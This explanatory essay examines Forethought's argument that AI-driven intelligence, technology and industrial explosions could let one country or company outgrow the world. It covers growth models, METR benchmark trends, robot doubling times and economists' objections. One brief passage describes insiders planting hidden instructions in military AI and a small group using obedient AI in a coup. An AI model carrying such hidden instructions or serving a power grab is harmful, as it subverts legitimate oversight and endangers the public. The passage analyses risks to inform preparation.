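# Forethought's case that an intelligence explosion could give one country or company decisive dominance

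## What does Forethought claim, and why would AI research speed up everything else?

Forethought is a research organisation that studies how very advanced AI could change the world and how people might prepare for it. In 2025 its researchers argued in three texts that AI able to do research could set off very fast growth in technology and then in industry, which could leave one country or company stronger than all others combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) set out the basis for this argument in March in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published "The Industrial Explosion" in May, and Davidson published "Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?" in August.

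Forethought's writers are more confident in some of these claims than in others. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI will compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Davidson and Hadshar describe the two later texts, which argue that such progress could lead to dominance, as rough or speculative.

Forethought's case begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. Once such AI does much of the research that improves AI, its abilities would rise very rapidly in an intelligence explosion. The same AI researchers would then turn to other fields and cause a technology explosion, a large and sustained speed-up in progress across the sciences and engineering. Better robots would follow, and once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves, physical production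 would grow rapidly in an industrial explosion. Whoever leads at that point may pull away from everyone else and gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

### A research workforce that grows 25-fold a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI research effort grows far faster than the world's supply of human researchers, which grows by at most about 4 per cent a year. They measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution. Companies are adding chips, which raises the computing power available for running models about 2.5-fold a year. Models of a given ability also become roughly ten times cheaper to run each year. For example, the price of matching GPT-3.5, a leading model of late 2022, fell from $20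 to about $0.04 per million tokens (fragments of text) in under three years. Together, the two trends allow the population of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year.

Even this growth changes little while AI does only a very small share of the world's research. It starts to matter at parity, when AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers combined. The paper describes two scenarios for the decade after that.

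| Growth per year | Trend in early 2025 | Conservative case after parity | Aggressive case after parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 4.5x | none | 2x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 2.5x | 5x |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5x | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | at least 25x | 5x | 25x |
| AI research effort over ten years | – | about 10 million-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

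Algorithmic efficiency here means how little computing it takes to train a model to a given standard. In the conservative case parity arrives only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. (A later passage in the paper puts the conservative increase at ten billion-fold. Fivefold growth for ten years gives ten million, as in the table.)

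MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades, and part of their evidence has since become stronger. In early 2025, the length of task that leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months. They extrapolated from this that AI could do many month-long expert tasks within three to six years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who work with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They track the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the present pace, the time horizon would reach a working month of some 170 hours in about ten months, after fewer than three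 more doublings.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty about human completion times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress was therefore easy, but today's horizons are well past that range.

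The more serious doubt is whether the trend carries over to work outside the test suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Parity in research requires success at this messier work, so the 3.6-month doubling is better evidence that AI is moving towards parity than of when it will get there.

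### When does AI improvement feed itself?

AI that improves AI software yields better AI, which can improve the software again without more hardware. This software feedback loop may not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the photocopier. The 1959 Xerox 914 saved researchers time, including those at Xerox designing the next copier, but copiers did not improve explosively. AI could follow the same pattern if one generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the next, which then managed only a 1.5-fold gain, with gains continuing to shrink after that.

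The loop can sustain itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance. Past data from several software fields suggest that it generally does, and Forethought estimates a roughly even chance that the loop would make progress accelerate. It also thinks there is a lot of room for improvement before progress levels off, since by one rough measure, language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood.

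Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quantify the current feedback loop in AI research. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. With human labour and computing power held fixed, the loop sustains itself if an improvement leads to a further improvement at least as large. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmark scores. On their estimates, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, and a doubling of research effort sustains a doubling of efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

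The actual figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean about 4 per cent per point. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger, because each new point seems to be worth more to researchers than the last.

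This verdict could easily change because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, an estimate from 2024. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent reading. Other evidence raises the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, and if research effort is growing that much faster than assumed, each unit of effort produces less progress. A shortfall today also wouldn't refute Forethought's even odds, which apply once AI has taken over AI research, because Cunningham and colleagues measure a period when AI mostly assists.

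Later evidence points to real acceleration. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. With other developers' models included, the estimate falls to 1.4 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The doubled rate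 also does not show that the loop would sustain itself, because AI companies were adding chips and staff over the same period.

Forethought's argument depends heavily on what kind of AI ability is accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to optimise AI algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI requires only the narrow kind, so benchmark scores could rise quickly while the rest of the economy, and much of science, benefited little. There are signs of this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the measured speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and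 METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Narrow progress may spill over into broader ability, but an intelligence explosion in AI laboratories would not automatically bring a technology explosion.

### A century of progress in a decade

Suppose the abilities are broad enough. How much more research effort would it take to make technology advance ten times as fast? MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

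growth rate of technology = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponents λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about thirty times faster. Ideas also become harder to find once the easy ones have been found, which is called "fishing out". With β at 2.4, each doubling of the technology level cuts the growth from a given research effort by a factor of about five. Both values come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues covering 1930 to 2015.

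If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology in this model improves by 1.25 per cent a year, close to the historical pace. A tenfold speed-up requires effort to jump about 21.5-fold at once, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and then to grow by 40 per cent a year, because new ideas get harder to find. Over ten years that multiplies effort by about 620. If effort grows steadily instead of jumping at the start, it has to roughly double every year.

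By comparison, a ten million-fold rise is enormous. Forethought calculates that its conservative case would produce more than three hundred years of progress in the decade. That case includes no software feedback loop, so the technology explosion does not depend on the even odds above, but it does require parity and assumes that research is limited mainly by a lack of thinking.

### The limits of thought

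Critics dispute that last assumption. Research needs laboratories, equipment and experiments, and some experiments, such as drug trials, can't be hurried. Without more laboratories, a million extra scientists would soon have to wait for space to run their experiments.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow things down but doubt that it would prevent a century of progress in a decade. They argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance quickly even if particle physics made no progress. With so much AI labour available, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing and analysing the best experiments. People, and later robots, could run more of them in parallel. AI researchers would also have advantages over human ones, such as expertise in many fields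 at once.

The point about averages is the weakest, at least for this chain of argument. A century's progress in mathematics and software would be astonishing, but it would not produce robots or power stations. An industrial explosion needs advances in the fields where researchers have to build physical things and test them.

Forethought also tests the objection in its equation. It gives cognitive work a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, and holds the physical inputs fixed. By its figures, cognitive effort would then have to rise roughly 7,400-fold, which is within the ten thousand-fold it allows for, and the conservative case still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand. But this form of the equation assumes that cognitive work can replace physical inputs without limit, which is the point in dispute.

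A footnote to the paper, which credits the economist Phil Trammell, considers a less favourable case. AI researchers do the work that can be done in parallel first, and are then increasingly left waiting for one experiment to finish before they can start the next. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Even ignoring fishing out, a ten million-fold increase in effort raises technological growth to only 19.6 per cent a year, against the 15 per cent that counts as a tenfold speed-up in this version. The paper concedes that its case "no longer seems clear" under these assumptions. Growth also reaches 19.6 per cent only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold each year, growth averages about 10.6 per cent, which produces some seventy years of progress in ten. That would still transform the world, but it falls short of the tenfold speed-up that the main model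 comfortably exceeds, and fishing out would reduce it further. The result depends more on how much research has to happen in sequence than on the exact number of AI researchers.

### Four routes to concentrated power

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe four ways a technology explosion could concentrate power, in the extreme case in a single country, company or person. In principle, it could also make every country richer and leave the balance of power largely unchanged.

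Even dictators have long needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. Automated militaries and bureaucracies that follow the ruler's commands would remove that constraint.

Military power grabs would also become easier. Insiders could plant hidden instructions in the AI that runs an army, foreign enemies could hack it, and sitting leaders could turn it against their own state. A company at the technological frontier might build an automated military force from scratch.

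First-mover advantages would let an early leader turn a temporary edge into a permanent one. The leader could buy up critical minerals and the best sites for power generation before others recognized their value, file huge numbers of patents, or shape regulation to suit itself.

Economic power can become concentrated without a coup or any lawbreaking. If machines do most of the work, income goes to the owners of capital and land, and people who own neither can no longer catch up by working. Faster growth can also widen the differences between countries' growth rates and shorten the time one economy needs to outgrow another. If growth is superexponential, meaning the percentage rate itself keeps rising, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even when every country follows the same path. Davidson built his August argument on this economic route, and it is the one examined in depth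 below.

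## How fast could an automated industrial economy grow?

The economic route to dominance depends on how fast a country can add factories, power stations and machines. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide that growth into three stages. First AI directs human workers, then robots replace the workers and build more robots, and finally atomic-scale machines take over construction.

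Forethought expects industrial growth to start later than the intelligence explosion, because thinking is easier to automate than physical work. Office work leaves documents and recordings that AI can learn from, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Forethought also expects industrial growth to be slower. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, but robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double.

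Production adds a further delay. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, but a company with a perfect robot design would need years to build millions of robots. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* assumes current output of 10,000 robots a year. If output doubled every year, manufacturers would need between six and seven years to build the first million.

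### Human workers under AI direction

In the first stage, workers would wear phones or other sensors, and AI would watch what they do and advise them in real time. It would also use the data to redesign production and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers would produce about twice as much, since the best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better organisation would triple output again, which is roughly the lead that top firms have over average ones. People who lost office jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about ten.

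The researcher David Manheim objected that the estimate for individual workers assumes a normal distribution, in which even the best are not far above average. If the distribution has a fat tail, some workers are many times better than the rest, and the possible gain is larger. Benjamin Todd, who has written on how quickly robot production could grow, replied that studies usually find a normal distribution outside elite knowledge work. Davidson and Hadshar's own evidence is mixed, since elsewhere in the note they cite a study in which workers three standard deviations above the median are 25 times as productive. Advice through an earpiece seems unlikely to raise a bricklayer's output that much.

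The assumed doubling of the manual workforce looks too high for the world as a whole, where manual workers already far outnumber office workers, but it is more plausible in a rich country. In either case, the tenfold gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Continued growth requires machines that can replace human workers.

### Machines that build machines

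Once robots can do all physical work, they can also make more robots. A network of factories could together make all the parts and machines needed to reproduce the network, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Many of the first robots would be humanoid, because today's equipment suits human bodies, but later ones could take other forms.

In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. The software feedback loop may fade out, but robots could keep doubling in number even if their design never improved, as long as they had energy and materials. Better designs would make each doubling faster.

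Large machines will eventually reach a limit on how fast they can build things. Davidson and Hadshar expect nanotechnology to follow because smaller objects are quicker to build, just as bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms. Several readers asked why a superintelligent AI would bother with large robots. Davidson and Hadshar accept that growth could be faster if AI developed nanotechnology early, but their estimates don't rely on it.

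### How long would the first doubling take?

Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how quickly the number of robots could first double. Both assume today's physical technology and as much AI as is needed to control it.

The first estimate starts from existing factories. In 2022, US manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value. If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, matching the existing stock would take 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about 2.1 years. Labour costs and construction delays would lengthen this, while running factories day and night would shorten it. Superhuman management might cut it by a further factor of two to four, and the authors settle on roughly a year or less. Including compounding would strengthen their case, because new machines start producing before the two years are up. With continuous reinvestment, the stock would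 double in about 1.4 years even without the other adjustments.

The second estimate is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would do three times as much work, and skilled direction by AI would double that, making its work worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the same price and also suggests a doubling time of months.

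But the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because manufacturers spread the cost of a building over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each new factory would have to pay for itself in one year, and that part of the robot's price would rise tenfold. New factories also take a year or two to build. Davidson and Hadshar think these problems largely disappear at a doubling time of about two years. They then allow for savings on human engineers and managers, and again estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

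Their note contains several errors, though none changes the result much. Its summary table inverts both ratios, which would mean that more productive factories take longer to double. The note also has billions instead of trillions in the manufacturing figures. It puts robots' output over two years at six times their output over five months, but the correct ratio is 4.8.

More importantly, the main text puts the first doubling time "on the order of a year", but the appendix puts it at "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years when demand was high, while the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. A range of one to three years fits this evidence better than a firm estimate of one year.

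### Why growth would accelerate

If robots become half as expensive to make, the same effort produces twice as many, and the robot population grows twice as fast. To estimate how soon this would happen, Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves, which show how a product's unit cost falls as cumulative production rises.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
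| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

The figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data. The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy use cumulative research spending instead of units produced. To apply them, Davidson and Hadshar have to assume that total research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. They conclude that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

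Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6 years

There would be 8 times as many robots after three years, 64 times as many after four and a half, and 512 times as many after five and a quarter. The formula gives an infinite number by the end of the sixth year, so physical limits must end the process before then. That date depends heavily on the assumptions. If the doubling time halves after every doubling, the formula reaches infinity in two years. If the first doubling takes two years and the doubling time halves only after every five doublings, it takes twenty years.

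*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how accelerating growth in AI research could end, and the same mathematics applies to robots. If each generation needs some minimum time, growth accelerates to the fastest possible rate and then continues exponentially at that rate. The total later levels off as it approaches a separate limit.

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate that minimum doubling time. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Bacteria can double in hours but may be too simple to build complex machines. In the worked example, after five and a quarter years the number of robots would be doubling nearly as fast as a rat population.

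The authors call doubling in days or weeks an upper bound on the speed of growth. One reader objected that evolution need not have found the fastest design, just as a cheetah's top speed is not a limit for robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers a reason: evolution cannot make an organism less fit in the short term to build something that will allow faster reproduction later. The objection is right, since animals show only that doubling in days is possible for something with a brain. But a fruit fly doesn't have to smelt metal or make computer chips, so its doubling time is weak evidence that an industrial economy could grow as fast.

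Energy probably limits the total number of robots. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth, and producing much more energy than that would make the planet uninhabitable. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 5 per cent of the sunlight could run 10¹⁴ robots as efficient as human bodies, a billion times the number of humanoid robots built by 2025. Davidson and Hadshar extend their experience curves over this billionfold increase and get final doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last figure is absurd, which suggests that the curves cannot hold over such a range.

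### Would mines and power stations keep up?

Robots could improve so much in this calculation because so few exist now. Going from 100,000 robots to the energy limit takes about thirty doublings, and each doubling adds experience. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories, machines and infrastructure may improve more slowly with experience and could hold robots back.

Forethought sees room for world energy use to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which is only ten to thirteen doublings. Suppose energy supply also starts with a doubling time of one year. If costs halve after every two doublings, the fast end of the range for energy, the doubling time falls to between four and twelve days by the time energy use reaches its limit. If costs take ten doublings to halve, it falls only to about five or six months. Robots cannot outgrow their power supply for long, so weekly doublings would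 require energy technology to improve unusually fast.

One reader pointed out that a solar panel must collect enough energy to make its replacement, which takes today's panels around a year. Another replied that duckweed, a small water plant, can double in days using sunlight alone. This energy payback time is therefore a serious constraint on the first few doublings, but probably not a permanent one.

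Raw materials might also run short. Davidson and Hadshar reply that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and improved mining. They add that the human body is made of abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen, so a capable robot wouldn't need rare ones. Critics answer that for most of history people lived close to the limit of what their land could feed.

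The modern record is also less reassuring than it looks because it comes from economies that took decades to double, which gave them time to open mines and develop substitutes. An economy that doubled every year without using materials more efficiently would have to double its mining capacity every year too. Forethought accepts that resources could be a bottleneck along the way.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* proposes a way to measure how close industry is to reproducing itself. The method follows each dollar spent on a product down the supply chain and calculates what share goes to capital rather than workers. A rising share in the industries that make robots, chips and power equipment would be better evidence of an approaching industrial explosion than robot sales alone.

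### Why many economists expect slower growth

Economists disagree about whether automation could make growth explosive. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that it could if AI fully automated both production and research, but that bottlenecks might prevent this. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel revised some of Acemoglu's assumptions and estimated 0.7 points a year.

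Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, develop the objection in detail. They treat production as a chain of tasks that are all essential, so the tasks that machines cannot yet do well are "weak links" that limit total output. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

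Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which means that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by about 19 per cent. Even if machines became infinitely productive at 95 per cent of all tasks, output would rise only 3.6-fold.

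This view has some historical support. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), citing an essay by Charles Jones, reports that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Over that period, US income per person still grew at its usual 2 per cent a year.

The 19 per cent gain is much smaller than Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain, though both come before robots take over, because Jones and Tonetti hold physical work fixed. Davidson and Hadshar instead assume that AI makes manual workers more productive and that former office workers join them. Most of the tenfold gain therefore depends on how well AI can manage people and factories.

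Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with automation and research speeding each other up. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040. Output would then double in seven to eight years, far slower than Forethought expects from robots. In this faster case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

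That exception is important. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) reaches a similar result in another growth model, where human labour remains necessary, however much computing power there is, if machines can never do even one essential physical task. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

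Davidson and Hadshar's second stage begins when machines can do all physical work, and Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth under that condition. The disagreement is mostly about when, or whether, machines will reach that point. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, predicts robots with general human abilities around 2030 and economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises an earlier version of the model because its new ideas are not aimed at particular tasks. In practice, companies would have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks.

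The weak-link argument is stronger against rapid growth of the whole economy than against rapid growth of industry, which matters more for military power. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some work may need people for decades, such as caring for a dementia patient at night or running a kindergarten. A shortage of carers and teachers could hold back national income without stopping robot factories from building more robots. But industry has weak links too. As long as mines or chip factories need human technicians, the supply of technicians limits how fast they can expand.

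### Would authoritarian states grow faster?

In the January podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in industrial growth. If they do, an authoritarian state could achieve industrial dominance even if it wasn't the first to develop AGI.

One possible source of this advantage is saving. Davidson and Hadshar's first two estimates assume that owners reinvest everything their machines produce. If this allows one country to double its industry every year, a second country with the same technology that reinvests only half would double its industry every two years. After six years, the first would have grown 64-fold and the second 8-fold, even without any improvement in technology. An authoritarian government may find it easier to hold down consumption for that long than a democratic one whose voters want to enjoy their new wealth.

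Regulation could have a similar effect. Waiting a year for permission to build a power station hardly matters in an economy that doubles every thirty years, but in an industrial explosion it could set the economy back by a doubling. A government that faces no courts or local opposition could approve mines, factories and power lines much faster.

Historical comparisons across countries suggest that industrialisation, measured by indicators such as steel production and energy consumption, is one of the few areas where autocracies may outperform democracies. But Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump’s personalist rule* points out that most of the richest countries are democracies. The exceptions tend to be small and, apart from Singapore, to rely heavily on natural resource exports.

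If AI supplies the new ideas and robots supply the labour, investment would matter more than it does now, so past growth may be a poor guide. But democracies can also choose high saving and quick permits, and an autocrat may spend the proceeds on palaces or on keeping supporters loyal. An authoritarian state would gain most if its rivals were slow to change course. If its economy doubled every year, it would grow eightfold during a three-year delay.

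## Could the leader outgrow the rest of the world?

Fast industrial growth gives a country dominance only if the rest of the world falls behind. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that the leader in AI could pull so far ahead economically that it would not need to attack anyone to become dominant.

### How a small lead could grow

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every thirty years. When two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. If the US economy is eight times the size of Britain's today, it will still be eight times as large after a century of equal growth.

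Davidson expects this pattern to end once machines can do all the work and build more machines, because growth would then become superexponential. His Superexponential Growth Argument uses this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. An economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, and k is 1/1200. The first initially grows by 5 per cent a year and the second by 3.3 per cent.

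| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Time until leader's output next doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 10 years |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 5 years |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% | 6 months |
| 19.9 | 12,000 | 119 | 99% | 18 days |

The leader gets from 92 to 99 per cent only if its output doubles within months and then within weeks. Real factories may never grow output that fast, and the equation gives infinite output in year 20. But Davidson shows in a footnote that the argument can work with slower growth. At today's 3 per cent growth, an economy that is 50 per cent larger is about 14 years ahead. If the follower follows the same growth path 14 years later and both economies eventually double every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead and 128 times as large.

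The outcome therefore depends on how many times the leader doubles in size during the follower's delay. A follower that can shorten the delay by growing faster than the leader did at the same stage may never fall far behind. If growth eventually stops at physical limits, followers will reach those limits too, unless the leader has claimed most of the resources in space by then.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

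The equation treats each country as a separate economy, but countries trade, so Davidson assumes that a trading bloc grows according to its combined output. The US produces about 25 per cent of world output, so the other countries would outgrow it if they all traded with one another and had the same technology. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the other countries without trading with them.

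Davidson thinks the US could reach that level, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. US output is now a third of the rest of the world's. If that ratio rose eightfold, to 8 to 3, the US would produce a little over 70 per cent of the world total. The same calculation gives China two-thirds.

The analogy with Britain is weak. Britain took four centuries to raise its share of world output by seven percentage points, and its population grew enormously over that time. The US would have to gain almost 48 points, going from about a quarter of world output to about three-quarters. Even in 1900, Britain produced less than a tenth of the world's output. Its history is evidence that an industrial leader can multiply a small share, but not that any country can produce more than half of the total.

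A bloc of countries would need less growth than a single country to dominate the world economy. By Davidson's figures, the US, the EU, Japan, the UK, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent of world output, though without Canada their share would fall below half.

Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Without trade, for example, the US would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its majority, and if economies were doubling every week, it would recover within weeks. He thinks the leader would more likely withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to negotiate terms that let it keep outgrowing the rest of the world.

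His reply works only if the losses are about equal and growth is already very fast. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of its production while everyone else lost half, it would be left with half of the total. If its output then doubled every year, it would need about 19 months to recover. It could keep its lead through that delay if its rivals were many years behind, but not if they were only a few months behind.

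### Why technology would spread

Davidson thinks technological diffusion is the strongest objection. A leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can copy, buy or steal them. Japan and China grew much faster than the US for decades by adopting existing technology. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its R1 model by copying and improving on training techniques from US companies. OpenAI made models similar to its o1 easier to build just by publishing a chart of how o1 improved with more computing time per answer. Rivals can also train their own AI on the output of any model on sale, or buy a robot and take it apart.

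Companies in the leading country would have strong commercial reasons to spread their technology abroad. US AI companies would have abundant cognitive labour, which is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of those are outside the US. An American AI might direct German workers in existing German factories to build advanced robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany too. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German manufacturer might keep most of the profit. If the US banned its AI companies from selling this labour abroad, they would lose much of their revenue, and their customers could turn to Chinese competitors.

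Each sale makes the US richer, but the rest of the world also learns something from it, and the seller has no reason to take that into account. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that raise its own country's income. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, and he describes two ways it could happen. The US and its allies could extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a Chinese-led bloc could do the same against them. Alternatively, a small group could seize power in a coup and use obedient AI to run the government and economy.

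Members of a bloc might fear that some of them would later outgrow the others, but Davidson argues that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard to stop its technology from spreading, and he doesn't know whether any country would do that.

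### How long do leads last?

A government could lose its lead because AI models are easy to steal. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest protects a company against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and they could not reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes. A state that steals a model gets the result of the leader's research at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the thief would need the skill to use and improve the model, and that AI may eventually help defenders more than attackers. The thief would also need enough chips to run the model, and export controls can limit access to them.

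The lag between open-weight models and the best proprietary ones gives a rough measure of how quickly followers catch up without theft. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days these models took to match earlier scores of the best proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

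If industry doubled every year, the leader would be only about 19 per cent larger than a follower 93 days behind on the same path. If it doubled every month, the leader would be about eight times as large. Today's lags are therefore short enough to prevent dominance at the growth rates Forethought expects at first, but perhaps not at the faster rates it expects later.

A country with access to a model still has to adopt it across its own economy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technology affects the rise of great powers, calls this "diffusion". He argues in an ECIPE podcast interview, *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, that it matters more than being first to invent. Germany dominated the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century but never overtook Britain in productivity. The US did, partly because its universities trained chemical engineers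 who took the new methods into oil refining, food preservation and other industries. Electricity took about four decades to raise productivity across the US economy because factories had to reorganise around it.

Ding also cites a 2015 study which found that new technology was reaching leading companies in other countries faster than before, but that the gap between those companies and the rest of their own economies had widened. A rival could have a good copy of the leader's AI within months and still take years to use it fully. But the leader faces the same delay at home, so the country that leads in AI may not be the one that grows fastest. Ding thinks the US is well placed because it has 159 universities that can train ordinary AI engineers, compared with 29 in China. This advantage would shrink if AI did the engineering and taught the workers, and adoption could then be much faster than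 it was with electricity.

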